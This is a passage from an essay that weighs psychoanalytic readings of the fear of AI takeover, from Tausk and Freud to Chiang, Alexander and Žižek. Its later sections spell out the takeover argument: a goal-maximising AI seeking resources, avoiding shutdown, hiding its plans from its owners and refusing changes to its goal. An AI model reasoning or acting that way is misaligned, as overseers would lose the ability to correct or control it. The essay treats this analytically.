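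Tausk's main case was Natalija A., a thirty-one-year-old former philosophy student who had been deaf for years. She said that an electrical machine made in Berlin had influenced her for six and a half years. She described it as having the shape of her own body, with a trunk like a coffin lid, lined with silk or velvet, and batteries for internal organs. When someone struck the machine, she felt the blow in the same place. She believed the man using it against her was a college professor she had turned down. At first she described the machine's limbs as natural, but some weeks later she said they were only drawn on the lid. She also said that the machine used to have genitals, and that she stopped having sexual sensations when they disappeared.

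Tausk concluded from this that the machine was a projection of the patient's own body. She no longer felt her sensations as hers, so she placed them in an apparatus outside herself, then removed its human features so that she would not recognise it. He suspected that more typical influencing machines, which look nothing like a person, developed in the same way.

Tausk saw some of the problems himself. He had only a single case, and it was a rare variant. He also had a rival hypothesis, drawn from dreams about machines, that the apparatus stood only for the patient's genitals. He thought the two hypotheses were about equally good and worried that this made both "improbable or worthless", though he went on to look for a theory that would reconcile them. Little evidence could have counted against his reading, because he took any resemblance between the machine and the patient as confirming the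 projection and any lack of resemblance as a sign that she had disguised it. When Natalija A. couldn't say whether the machine had her head, Tausk took this as conclusive proof that it did.

His account of how the delusion develops holds up better. Many patients had the same strange sensations but blamed no machine, so he argued that the sensations came first and patients later added the machine to explain them. Other cases suggest that people take the explanation from the technology of their day. *Psycho Machine* recounts how James Tilly Matthews, around 1800, described an "air-loom" that tormented him with levers, valves, batteries and gas. A critic of AI warnings could similarly argue that a general unease came first and that AI is only the latest thing people blame for it.

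The comparison would need a lot of care. Tausk was explaining sensations that patients already had and a machine that didn't exist, whereas AI exists and the people who warn about it are making a forecast. Well-founded fears also follow new technology, as the fear of nuclear war did. And unlike a rogue AI, the influencing machine has an operator; Natalija A. was afraid of the professor she believed was operating hers. The pattern Tausk found is closer to the suspicion that a company or a government is using AI to manipulate people's thoughts than to the fear of a system that nobody controls.

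Not all psychiatric patients who fixate on machines feel persecuted by them. *Apocalypse Now!* (2020), an essay on Freud and his successors, compares Natalija A. with Joey, the "mechanical boy" described by the psychologist Bruno Bettelheim. Joey lacked his parents' love and found comfort in cardboard and tinfoil devices, which let him escape feeling. The essay concludes that the idea of the machine takes over when human life becomes unbearable. If that's right, despair could lead a person to welcome machines as easily as to fear them.

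### Guilt moved onto a machine

In his 1917 essay, Freud illustrates displacement with a child who is afraid of his father and becomes afraid of a dog or a horse instead. An analyst who suspects displacement can look for separate evidence about the father and check whether the fear of the animal eases when things improve at home.

Heffernan applies the idea to AI. She distinguishes people with "purely cynical motives" from the "true believers", and diagnoses the believers. She argues that the AI industry consumes vast resources, harms society and treats nature, including people, as a machine to exploit. In her account, believers know about the damage but can't admit their responsibility for it. Psychoanalysts call this *disavowal*, which means knowing something while acting and feeling as if one did not. Believers attach their anxiety instead to stories of robot revolt, which the industry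 has mistaken for forecasts. They then project their own habits onto the machines, imagining that something cleverer will dominate them as they have tried to dominate the living world.

The fears about machines match human faults rather well. People who worry about AI often compare humanity's future with that of the mountain gorilla, whose survival depends on what humans do. Heffernan finds it telling that they worry about humans ending up like the gorillas instead of worrying about the gorillas themselves.

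Her main example of projection is weaker. Hinton told CNN that a much smarter AI would be very good at manipulation, because "it will have learned that from us". Heffernan takes him to be projecting human vices onto machines. But people who project a trait don't recognise it as their own, and Hinton says outright that the manipulation comes from us. He may also be right, since language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it by people trying to get their way. *Beyond the black box* (2025) reports Luca Possati's argument that people unconsciously transfer emotions and fantasies to AI systems, which then embody them. People who see their own traits in a horse or a tree trunk are simply mistaken, but a machine trained on human behaviour may really have some of those traits.

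Heffernan doesn't say what would count against the displacement itself, but fear in people who have nothing to displace could, for example. In 1951, when there was no AI industry to feel guilty about, Turing expected machines to take control. Heffernan might answer that the mechanistic view of nature is much older than the industry, and so is the damage. But then nearly everyone in the industrial world would share the guilt, so it couldn't explain why only some of them fear AI.

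People who don't disavow ecological damage also fear AI. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed the Statement on AI Risk, and few people have done more to make others face ecological damage. One signature doesn't refute a claim about the industry's true believers, but it shows that people can come to the same fear without disavowal.

Enthusiasts are the hardest cases for Heffernan to explain. Many people in the industry share responsibility for its energy use, and so have as much to disavow as their frightened colleagues, but they think talk of extinction is nonsense. Heffernan's own reading of Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) includes an enthusiast, Professor Hobby. He has lost his son, and New York is under water. He responds to both disasters by manufacturing robot boys, and he isn't afraid of them at all. If disavowal produces men like Hobby, it predicts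 enthusiasm about AI at least as well as it predicts fear.

Displacement should also move a feeling onto something more tolerable, and it isn't obvious that rogue machines are more tolerable. A victim of rogue machines is innocent in a way that a polluter isn't, but an AI executive who signs a warning that AI might cause human extinction is admitting to something much worse than using a lot of electricity.

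Her thesis would look stronger if surveys found that AI developers who avoid the subject of environmental damage fear a takeover more than colleagues who discuss the damage freely. Without such evidence, she has shown only that the fear of AI resembles guilt about the industry, which is a reason to suspect displacement but doesn't establish it.

### Sex and parentage on film

In stories about machines, film critics have found desires that none of these accounts would predict. Andreas Huyssen's essay "The Vamp and the Machine" (1981) is about Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), in which the inventor Rotwang builds a female robot to replace Hel, the woman he loved, who had left him for the master of the city and died giving birth to the master's son. On the master's orders, Rotwang gives the robot the face of Maria, a young woman whom the workers trust. The false Maria dances half naked for a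 crowd of staring rich men, then incites the workers to wreck the machines. This floods the workers' homes, and they burn her at the stake.

Huyssen argues that the robot in *Metropolis* is a woman because men saw in both technology and female sexuality a power that might escape their control, and projected one fear onto the other. Eighteenth-century craftsmen had built mechanical men and women without much preference, he says, and writers began to favour women only in the nineteenth century, when machines had come to seem threatening. In his reading, burning the robot removes both threats, so the workers can return peacefully to their machines.

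This reading fits *Metropolis*, where one robot performs the dance and starts the riot, and where Rotwang has made a woman without a mother. But it would be a bad general theory of machine fear. If the fear of machines were largely men's fear of women, most frightening machines should be female, but Frankenstein's creature, the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the Terminator are not.

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), a network of machines that has nearly wiped out humanity sends a cyborg back in time to kill Sarah Connor before she can give birth to John, the leader of the human resistance. John sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her, and Reese becomes John's father. Constance Penley, in "Time Travel, Primal Scene, and the Critical Dystopia" (1986), reads the plot as a version of what Freud called the primal scene, a child's memory or fantasy of its parents having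 sex. John does more than the child who watches, because he chooses his own father. For Penley, this fantasy explains much of the appeal of time-travel stories.

Penley's Freudian reading is convincing about the time loop but has little to do with the cyborg. If the killer were a human assassin, the son would still arrange his own conception, and without the love story the machines would be just as frightening. Penley doesn't claim otherwise. She reads the parents in Freudian terms but takes the machines at face value, so the two approaches are evidently compatible. She notices how many everyday gadgets help the killer. Sarah's flatmate is wearing headphones and doesn't hear it coming, and an answering machine gives away where Sarah is. Penley values the film because it traces the catastrophe to decisions about technology that people were making in 1984.

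### When the analysts are afraid

In *Fear and Prompting*, published in the *Journal of the American Psychoanalytic Association*, Langlois (2026) describes a "moral panic" about AI among psychotherapists and interprets it as *splitting*, a defence that divides the world into wholly good and wholly bad. In this reading, therapists put the human on one side and the technological on the other. Langlois objects that people have never existed apart from their tools, and compares the division to the one that colonisers drew between themselves and the people they ruled. Langlois advises analysts to examine their own emotional reactions to AI, and to separate the technology from the capitalist and colonialist systems that deploy it.

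*The Machine That Does Not Dream*, an essay by Buchman on the American Psychoanalytic Association's website, may illustrate what Langlois has in mind. Buchman is not alarmist and recommends tolerating uncertainty, but she is certain that AI has no unconscious and no inner life, and she treats the idea that it might be conscious as a fantasy. In her view, people who entertain the idea may want to displace dependency, vulnerability and mortality onto something that never tires. Langlois might call her firm line between people and machines splitting, and Cambria and colleagues might call it denial. Buchman could reply that both are idealising a computer program. None of these diagnoses helps determine whether a machine can have an inner life.

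Therapists also have a plainer reason to worry, because chatbots may take their patients. Barratt lists psychotherapists and psychoanalysts among the professionals whom AI is already starting to put out of work. In principle, the explanations can be told apart here. Jentsch would expect the alarm to fade as therapists got used to chatbots. If the cause is wounded pride, the alarm should be worst in therapists who think most highly of their own insight, and it might well appear as contempt. If the cause is money, the alarm should rise as their bookings fall. A therapist with a secure post and a long waiting list who still dreads chatbots would be better evidence for Langlois than one who has just lost half her patients to them.

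## Could the fear of AI conceal a wish?

The readings so far trace the fear of machines to another fear, to guilt, or to hurt pride. Freud also looked for wishes behind symptoms, and several writers now suggest that people who dread an AI takeover half want one. They might want punishment, for instance, or relief from having to decide things for themselves.

Two of Freud's later ideas make it conceivable that the fear of AI conceals a wish. In 1920 he proposed a *death drive*, a pull towards the lifeless state from which living things came. He had been puzzled that people compulsively repeat painful experiences, which makes little sense if they only seek pleasure. In 1923 he described the *superego*, the part of the mind that judges the rest of it. It goes on accusing people however well they behave, whereas good behaviour might satisfy an ordinary conscience.

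In *Perverse Disavowal and the Rhetoric of the End* (2022), the philosopher Alenka Zupančič returns to a 1915 essay in which Freud argued that nobody unconsciously believes in their own death, and that the fear of death usually comes from a sense of guilt. On that view, someone terrified of extinction may be expecting a punishment. But Freud also wrote there that nothing in our drives responds to a belief in death, which is hard to reconcile with the death drive he proposed five years later. He was more consistent about guilt, so the superego is probably a better starting point than the death drive for a theory of AI fear.

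### A judge who knows our values

The essayist Emmett Rensin (2026), in *We Want AI to Kill Us All*, combines the two ideas. He thinks that AI probably won't kill us, but that we badly want it to. He compares our promises to slow down and set limits to a drinker's oath, "sincere but powerless". In every age, he argues, people imagine a superior and dispassionate intelligence, whether God, aliens or a computer, that sees how wicked they have been and destroys them for it. He thinks people long for this punishment as well as fear it, because it would bring them peace.

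AI researchers call a system *aligned* if it pursues what people want it to, and the takeover argument is about systems that don't. Rensin instead sees the threat in aligned systems. In his account, a misaligned AI might happily help us with our wicked ends, whereas an aligned one "has satisfied its evaluator and turns to evaluate us". It has read the Beatitudes, knows the fate of sinners and can see how far we fall short.

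One can take this idea seriously without believing in an unconscious wish. Most people hold values they don't live up to, such as those about the poor or animals, and a powerful system that applied those values more literally than we do might well be dangerous. But that is a prediction about machines rather than a claim about what people secretly want. Researchers would call such a system misaligned, since its developers wouldn't have wanted it to kill people for failing to live up to their values.

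Rensin offers much less evidence for the wish itself. His main evidence is an interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman says that the best outcome is so good that describing it makes you "sound like a really crazy person", and that the bad one is "lights out for all of us". Rensin interprets this as swinging between bliss and annihilation. But nobody passes judgement in Altman's bad outcome. He mostly worries that someone will accidentally misuse a powerful system, and he says it isn't as if the AI "wakes up and decides to be evil". Altman also reads other people's views as symptoms, and thinks that traditional AI safety thinkers "reveal a lot more about themselves than they mean to".

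The AI in the takeover argument doesn't judge people either. A system whose goal was to count grains of sand would kill good and bad people alike, because both were using resources it needed. That death wouldn't satisfy someone who longed for a verdict on their sins. If the longing were behind the fear, we would expect frightened people to imagine an AI that cared what they had done.

### Roko's Basilisk

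In 2010, a user called Roko posted a thought experiment on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. He described a future superintelligence, built to protect humanity, that might punish everyone who had known it could exist but hadn't done all they could to help create it. If they were dead by then, it could simulate them and torture the simulations forever. Reading about the idea would therefore put a person at risk. Yudkowsky called the post stupid, and the forum banned discussion of "Roko's Basilisk", as the idea became known, for more than five years.

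Millar (2020), in *The Psychoanalysis of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that many of the forum's readers suffered psychological difficulties over the Basilisk. She sees the God of the Old Testament in it: "he's nice, but only if you deserve it". She also compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because so much is at stake if he exists.

Part of Millar's explanation is *enjoyment*, or *jouissance*, a term she takes from the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. It means an excessive satisfaction, distinct from pleasure, that disturbs people and can include pain, so somebody can enjoy a thought that torments them and keep returning to it. Millar finds this enjoyment in imagining a total intelligence from which nobody is exempt.

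That seems a good account of the Basilisk, which has a judge, a guilty party and readers who kept returning to the idea. It doesn't fit the takeover argument, in which a machine with the wrong goal has no reason to punish anyone. The Basilisk also needs much odder premises. As Millar points out, the AI must be able to recall all data and simulate everyone who ever lived, and a simulation of you must count as you. A reader can reject those premises without a theory of enjoyment and still worry about badly trained machines. Millar quotes the critic Ana Teixeira Pinto, who calls the content of Roko's thought experiment "symbolic, not scientific". She may be right about Roko, but her description doesn't apply to the simulated agent with the bucket over its head.

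Most of Millar's thesis is about AI in general, not the fear of it. She wants to replace the question of whether AI can think with "does it enjoy?", and she explores this through the sexbots in films such as *Ex Machina* and *Blade Runner 2049*.

### Letting something else decide

Grose describes a less lurid wish in *AI and Self-Erasure*, written for the American Psychoanalytic Association. He begins with *transference*, in which people carry childhood feelings over to someone or something in the present. A powerful technology reminds them of being small in a world of powerful adults. He accepts that some of AI's power is real and attributes the rest to transference.

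Grose notices that speakers often pause when superintelligence comes up, and he imagines they are thinking that an AI cleverer than us would be justified in ruling us. He thinks this confuses means and ends. AI may be extremely good at finding ways to reach a goal, but that doesn't entitle it to choose our goals. In his view, people who think it does are submitting to AI as a child submits to a parent, and are in effect saying "you take over, this is too much for me". He sees the same exhaustion behind American autocracy under Donald Trump. He traces this exhaustion to the loss of close-knit communities, which the sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies described in 1887.

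The people who warn of a takeover don't make this mistake. They say that a superintelligence could seize power, not that it would deserve to, and the word "justified" is Grose's. A pause in a conversation is weak evidence for that reading. Yudkowsky and Soares also want a ban, which would be an odd thing to want if they wished for a superintelligence to take over.

Grose explains submission better than he explains fear. He has a point about people who would let a chatbot choose their goals in life, and about officials who adopt AI to escape responsibility. He could also test the idea, because exhausted people should be more willing than others to leave such choices to a machine. But if the test succeeded, a widespread wish to hand over control would hardly be a reason to dismiss the fear. It would be a reason to expect people to lose control, much as they do in Butler's letter without being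 conquered.

### The authority behind the chatbot

Lacan's followers have mostly studied what people want from AI when they use it. They rely on his idea of the *big Other*, the authority that people imagine behind language, law and knowledge. Black and Johanssen (2025), in *The Subject of AI*, give the example of someone alone who swears when ChatGPT gives a useless answer. Nobody is listening, but the swearing is still a social act, addressed to an imagined witness who knows the rules. The big Other exists only as long as people behave as if it does. It is also incomplete, because no authority knows everything or can tell people exactly what it wants from them.

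Black and Johanssen argue that users easily come to treat a chatbot as what Lacan called the "subject supposed to know", as patients often treat their analyst, because it presents a blank box, accepts any question and always answers. Even users who trick a chatbot into breaking its own rules fit the theory, because provoking an authority is one way to make that authority feel real.

Black and Johanssen discuss fear only in a short passage of their article. They suggest that people who avoid AI because of what it might find out about them share the enthusiasts' belief that it knows everything, and that both groups ignore how often it gets things wrong. This is plausible for someone who avoids chatbots because they might see through him. It is less plausible for someone who worries about surveillance, since a company can misuse private messages without an omniscient machine. The takeover argument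 doesn't require omniscience either, since an AI would only have to be more capable than the people trying to stop it. Also, the failures that Black and Johanssen list, in mathematics and spatial reasoning for example, are from versions of ChatGPT that far stronger systems have since replaced.

### Žižek and the machine that needs us

In *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Subject*, Slavoj Žižek starts from a diagnosis that many Marxists would share, that AI is a case of *alienation*. Human beings collectively produced it, yet it appears to them as a foreign, independent power that rules over them. The obvious remedy is for them to recognise AI as their own work and bring it under their control.

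Žižek thinks this remedy rests on a misreading of Hegel. It assumes that people were complete before they lost hold of their product and could become complete again by taking it back. He follows Lacan in holding that a human subject comes into being only through alienation. A person tries and fails to express himself fully in words, for example, and for Žižek the subject *is* this failure. So there was never an undivided owner who could take the machine back. People can instead notice that the big Other is itself divided and full of gaps, and stop looking for a master inside the AI. Žižek says users know that a chatbot isn't a master but go on addressing it as one.

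This advice concerns how to think about AI and has little bearing on policy. A government could limit data centres without settling whether human subjects were ever whole. Žižek himself objects to Elon Musk's plan to make AI chips in space because they would be "totally out of any social control", so he evidently wants some of the control that the rejected remedy is meant to provide.

Žižek's remarks on *fantasy* have more to do with fear. People can never be sure what the big Other wants from them, so they imagine a scene that supplies an answer, which Lacan calls a fantasy. In *The Matrix*, machines keep human beings asleep and live on their energy. Žižek points out that this makes no sense as engineering, because the machines could easily have found a better source of power. He thinks the scene appeals to us because it makes us indispensable, even as batteries, and he calls it "our desperate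 attempt to assert our central role in the AI universe". He finds the same situation in Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to build "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it would still care about people once it became more powerful than them.

Žižek, then, finds a wish to matter to the machines in both a frightening film and a hopeful proposal. The takeover argument doesn't satisfy this wish, because the AI in it can do without us. Žižek himself concludes that giving up the fantasy means accepting that AI "can function without human agency", though earlier in the same talk he says that machines would fall apart if people disappeared. Psychoanalysis can't settle which of these is true, because that depends on whether machines could run their own power stations and chip factories.

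Žižek also describes AI as a "maternal superego" that orders its users to enjoy themselves and always leaves them wanting more. That may explain why people keep asking a chatbot questions, but it doesn't explain why they would fear AI.

### Calm as a symptom

Zupančič applies this kind of reading to people who are *not* afraid, in an essay about disavowal rather than AI. Someone who disavows climate change says "I know well, but all the same" and lives as before, whereas someone who denies it says it isn't happening. She told Oliver Adelson, in *We need Freud's forgotten concept to understand our political crisis*, that people who disavow may do more damage than those who deny, partly because there are many more of them.

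Zupančič adds that knowing about a danger can itself become a way of ignoring it. Her example is a headline in the film *Don't Look Up*: "Deadly comet about to hit Earth. Will there be a Super Bowl?" Once people have politely acknowledged the comet, they are free to talk about football. She thinks spectacular talk of doom can serve the same purpose. The rich and powerful like to make money out of a threat, so they have to keep talking about it without fully believing in it. Conspiracy theorists notice that the elites are carrying on as usual and conclude that the danger must be fake. Zupančič replies that the truth is worse, because the danger is real and the elites are crazy enough to ignore it.

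AI companies look like a promising case of disavowal. *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (Merchant, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and declared that almost everyone there and at OpenAI believes there is a decent chance that their systems could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. If he is right, many people believe this and still work there. Disavowal would explain their behaviour, but so would the belief that somebody else would build the same systems less carefully. An employee who has reasoned that way may be wrong without hiding anything from himself.

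A person can only disavow a danger that he knows about. Climate change meets that condition, but the existence of the danger from AI is in dispute. Thorstad has studied the takeover argument and finds it weak, so his calm needs no special explanation. The diagnosis of disavowal fits a sceptic much less well than an executive who warns of extinction and carries on regardless.

The concept of disavowal is also broad. Zupančič applies it to both calm acknowledgement and vivid catastrophism, and according to Carpov's review of her 2024 book on the subject, she finds it at the heart of outright denial too. Few reactions to a catastrophe fall outside it. The one she clearly exempts is a dread so deep that it makes people organise and fight for their future. She quotes the French writer Maurice Blanchot, who feared in 1964 that cool analysis of the atomic bomb would cost people "the fear that misleads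 but also warns". A campaigner against superintelligence might claim to have exactly this fear. In a later essay on AI, however, Zupančič suggests that perhaps we should worry less that AI will become a subject than that it won't, and will surround us with an overwhelming flow of language that has no subject behind it.

### Heads I win, tails you lose

If calm, alarm and denial can all be symptoms of the same thing, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the diagnosis. Karl Popper made this complaint about psychoanalysis after watching its admirers in Vienna in 1919. Popper (1962), in *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories*, recalls that his Marxist and Freudian friends saw confirmations everywhere. When somebody disagreed with them, they attributed it to class interest or repression and so treated it as further evidence.

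Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save it. A Freudian could say that the first suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation. The psychologist Alfred Adler could have explained both men's actions by feelings of inferiority. Unlike these theories, Einstein's theory of gravitation could have been refuted by observation. It implied that stars seen near the sun would appear slightly shifted, and astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse might have found no shift.

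Rensin's essay has the structure that Popper distrusted, in which any response can be taken to confirm the theory. Rensin reads the race to build AI as a sign that people want it to destroy them, and likens their promises to restrain it to drinkers swearing off drink. If they deny this wish, Rensin has already explained that fantasies are shameful and "usually denied". Popper's lesson for a public debate is to ask such a critic in advance what frightened people would have to say or do to show that the reading is wrong.

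Freud discusses this objection in a 1937 paper, which Lewkowicz, Bokanowski and Pragier reprint in *On Freud's Constructions in Analysis*. A scientist had gibed that analysts play "Heads I win, tails you lose" with their patients. Freud admits that a patient's No rarely makes an analyst abandon an interpretation, but he says that a No is not evidence *for* the interpretation either, and that a Yes is worth little by itself. He judges an interpretation by how the patient goes on. A correct one brings up new memories that complete and extend it, whereas a wrong one leaves the patient untouched.

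That answer is respectable in a consulting room, though it trusts the analyst a good deal. It doesn't help a critic in a public debate, because nobody can free-associate on behalf of "the fear of AI". When Rensin's readers tell him that they don't want AI to kill them, he has no further sessions in which he might discover he was mistaken. By Freud's own standard, he can't count their No in his favour. He also can't test the reading by persuading people of it and seeing whether their fear goes away. As e-flux's *Not Mother* explains, Freud found that patients can accept what they had repressed and still keep their symptoms.

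### Resemblance is not a cause

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, also a severe critic of Freud, thought Popper had misidentified the fault in Freud's theory. According to a University of Pittsburgh (2006) account of one of his talks, he said Popper called the theory unfalsifiable merely because Popper couldn't think of a way to falsify it. Popper also accused Freudians of inventing excuses to save the theory from refutation, but they wouldn't have needed any if nothing could refute it. In Simply Charly's *Testing Freud* (2010), Grünbaum says the theory can be false but has very weak support, in part because analysts influence what their patients say.

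His other main objection applies directly to essays about AI. Grünbaum (1999), in *The Hermeneutic Versus the Scientific Conception of Psychoanalysis*, accuses Freud of inferring that one thing caused another because the two were similar in theme. If the sight of a small cat makes someone think unconsciously of a huge tiger, the resemblance between cats and tigers doesn't explain why this person had the thought on this occasion. To show that X affects Y, a researcher has to compare cases with and without X and find that Y is more common in one group than in the other. Grünbaum adds that two things that resemble each other can also be causally linked, but the link needs separate evidence.

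A superintelligence does resemble an angry God, but that doesn't show that guilt makes people afraid of it. A psychologist could test this by checking whether people who judge themselves more harshly fear a takeover more than others who know as much about AI. None of the writers here reports such a comparison. Grünbaum's worry that an analyst may nudge a patient towards a convenient answer applies even more to an essayist, who can choose the quotations and leave out whatever doesn't fit.

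Some defenders of psychoanalysis would say that all this asks for the wrong kind of evidence. Karl Jaspers and Paul Ricoeur held that analysts deal in meanings rather than causes. *The Debate between Grunbaum and Ricoeur* (2016) takes Ricoeur's side and stresses the meanings that emerge from the stories analyst and patient create together. On this view, an interpretation succeeds, like a good reading of a novel, if it is coherent and makes sense of more of the details than its rivals do, even if it predicts nothing.

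Grünbaum replies that the defence confuses two senses of "mean". A child's spots mean measles because measles causes them. Three rings of a bus bell mean that the bus is full because the driver uses them to tell people so. A critic who says that fear of AI means guilt in the way that spots mean measles is making a causal claim and needs causal evidence. The second sense does not fit either, because frightened people are not using their fear to tell others that they feel guilty.

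A critic could still interpret the *image* of the superintelligence without making claims about the people who fear it. Coherence is a fair standard for such an interpretation, and readers judge Moretti on *Frankenstein* by it. By that standard, Millar's reading of the Basilisk does well, since the story plainly includes judgement and torture, and Rensin's reading of Altman does badly. But coherence is often not enough to choose between readings. Rensin sees a judge in the machine, Grose a parent who takes over, and Žižek a mother who looks after us. Each of these is coherent, and there is no patient to say which of them he recognises. A critic who accepts this standard also has to give up the claim that people fear AI *because* they want it to punish them.

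## Does the imagined superintelligence resemble its makers?

Readers can compare a description of a superintelligence with the people who wrote it, though they can't observe those people's unconscious wishes. Several critics pick out a trait of the imagined machine, such as ruthlessness, and find it in the people who fear the machine or in the world those people live in. They conclude that the fear is really about that trait. Ted Chiang argues that the fear is about capitalism, Steven Pinker that it is about male dominance, and Stephen Cave that it is about the idea that clever people should rule.

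The imagined superintelligence often does resemble its makers, but what the resemblance reveals about them depends on why the trait is in the description. A divorced novelist who writes about divorce has probably drawn on her own life, since she could have chosen another subject. But an accountant who once went bankrupt may warn a client of bankruptcy because of what is in the client's books. A critic who treats a trait as evidence about the makers therefore has to show that the argument for AI takeover doesn't need that trait.

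### Silicon Valley and the strawberry picker

In 2017, Elon Musk described an AI that picks strawberries. It redesigns itself to pick more of them and may decide that the best way to maximise output is to destroy civilisation and turn the earth's surface into strawberry fields. The science-fiction writer Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, suggested that technologists find this plausible because their own companies already behave this way. A start-up also tries to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly, and hardly anyone was regulating the internet companies.

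Chiang found it odd that a machine clever enough to solve any problem would never ask whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations don't either. Their leaders are presumably capable of it, but capitalism rewards them for replacing their own judgement of what is good with "whatever the market decides". He concluded that Silicon Valley had unconsciously created "a devil in their own image".

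He did not think the warnings were a ploy. If technology companies were using fear of AI to distract people from what they do with users' data, he reasoned, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook would be warning the loudest, but Zuckerberg was quite complacent about AI. This is a good argument against the ploy, and it works equally well against projection. Facebook's motto was once "Move fast and break things", so if running such a company made people imagine ruthless machines, Zuckerberg should have been afraid of AI too.

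The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He says he is reluctant to diagnose projection even in his own patients unless he knows them very well. He gives the example of a patient who says, "I think my husband hates our kids." An amateur therapist decides that the patient is the one who hates them, but the husband turns out to be abusing the children. Alexander also shows how easily the method works on true theories. By its logic, physicists imagined black holes, super-stars that suck in everything around them, because star physicists such as Einstein drew money away from the humanities, and Watson and Crick pictured DNA as two intertwined strands because they worked closely together.

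Alexander adds that Chiang is wrong about where the idea came from. Bostrom was a professor at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, as far as Alexander remembers, was living in Chicago. The technology billionaires took an interest later. (Turing and Good wrote about it even earlier, and neither came from the start-up world.) Chiang could reply that he was asking why so many technologists believe the scenario, not who invented it. That's fair, but then his theory explains only why an existing idea appealed to people like Musk.

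### What follows from wanting strawberries

Chiang thinks superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems too abstract for humans to understand, as easily as a ruthless machine. If he is right, the choice of the ruthless machine needs explaining, and Silicon Valley's habits might explain it.

Omohundro and Bostrom would deny that the choice is so free. They derive the machine's behaviour from its goal, without assuming anything about its temperament. Suppose the machine in Musk's example ranks its possible plans only by the number of strawberries it expects from each, with more always better, and is very good at predicting the world, including what people will do.

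Like the system that counts grains of sand, such a machine will prefer plans that give it more resources, in this case land, water and energy, and plans in which nobody switches it off. Anyone else who wants the land is an obstacle, which explains the monopoly that Chiang recognised. If the machine expects its owners to object, it will do better with plans they don't discover until it is too late.

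The same reasoning resolves Chiang's puzzle about stepping back. If the owners offered to change the machine so that it also valued meadows, it would have to judge the offer by its current goal. By that standard the offer is bad, because a machine that valued meadows would pick fewer strawberries. The machine may understand that people hate the plan, and it can examine the plan as carefully as a philosopher would and still find nothing wrong with it.

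This derivation doesn't depend on greed or a love of disruption, and it also applies to Chiang's mathematician. One of Alexander's readers, MrBubu, pointed out that if he cared only about proving theorems and were powerful enough, he would turn the atoms of other people's bodies into extra brain.

Anger, cruelty and pleasure in ruling don't follow from wanting strawberries, and a machine that wants only strawberries has no use for people to rule. Careful versions of the argument leave such traits out, though films usually add them. Exponential growth doesn't follow from the goal either, but from Good's separate claim that clever machines could design cleverer ones. The machine's ability to defeat everyone who tries to stop it is another large, separate assumption.

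The most important addition comes at the start, when the storyteller gives the machine a single goal with no upper limit. A machine designed to pick ten tonnes of strawberries and also respect its owners' wishes would be much less dangerous. (Bostrom argues that even a limited target might not be safe, because the machine could keep using resources to check that it had reached the target.) This lends some support to Chiang's suspicion, since the derivation assumes limitless maximising, and people who spend their days maximising growth may find that assumption more natural than others do.

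If capitalism and the strawberry picker look alike, this is partly because people have used the same mathematics to describe both. Economists had been describing firms and consumers as maximisers long before Silicon Valley existed, and Omohundro took his picture of a rational agent from them. In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi object that the people who dominate debates about AI risk start from this picture of ideally rational agents competing with each other. They prefer the approach of Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, who studied limited creatures that settle for what is good enough. This seems to me the most useful form of the complaint, because it doesn't require guessing at anyone's unconscious, and researchers can investigate how far trained systems behave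 like maximisers.

### Companies as slow AIs

Another science-fiction writer, Charles Stross, made a similar comparison in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk he gave in December 2017. Boing Boing (2017) summarised him as saying that business leaders project fears of their own companies onto computers, but most of the talk is about the companies themselves. He doesn't expect human-like AI any time soon, and proposes to learn about machines from "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations". Since 1844, anyone in Britain has been able to register a company for a fee, and the law treats it as a separate person.

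Stross compares companies to the *paperclip maximiser*, a standard example in which an AI converts all the metal in the solar system into paperclips. Companies make different products, but they all pursue revenue, because a company without it goes bust or a bigger one takes it over. A company usually earns revenue from its product, but sometimes it changes its surroundings instead, as carmakers did when they lobbied for laws that favoured cars over buses and trams. Stross estimates that the car industry, together with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses that depend on it, kills about 1.25 million people a year, though none of them needs to intend those deaths.

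Farrell and Shalizi go beyond companies in *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023). They take up an internet joke that pictures a chatbot as a *shoggoth* holding up a smiley face. In H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, shoggoths are shapeless monsters that served their creators and then rebelled. Farrell and Shalizi accept the comparison to a monster, but not the idea that it will rebel. They argue that people have lived for centuries among shoggoths such as the market, bureaucracy and even democracy.

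In their view, these systems resemble a language model because they condense more human knowledge than any one person could hold. A battery manufacturer doesn't have to understand lithium mining, for instance, because it can learn what it needs to know from the price of lithium. The systems seem friendly until somebody loses a job to a change in the market or gets into trouble over a rule. In *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) concludes that machine-learning systems won't rise up in anger and overturn us, any more or less than markets already have. He writes that such fantasies "tell us more about their authors" than about the world's real problems.

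But this likeness is an odd reason for calm. Another of Alexander's readers, komponisto, noticed that comparing AI with capitalism could show that AI is harmless only if capitalism were harmless, and Chiang believes the opposite. Alexander regards companies and superintelligences as two kinds of non-human optimiser. Facebook's employees know that offline friendships are good for us, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Companies are therefore evidence for a part of the takeover argument that many people find hard to believe, which is that a system can have full access to human values and ignore them.

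Farrell offers similar evidence when he quotes Shalizi's description of markets and bureaucracies as having no human-like purpose but "an implacable drive" to expand. If a market can have such a drive without wanting anything, a language model's lack of desires is little comfort.

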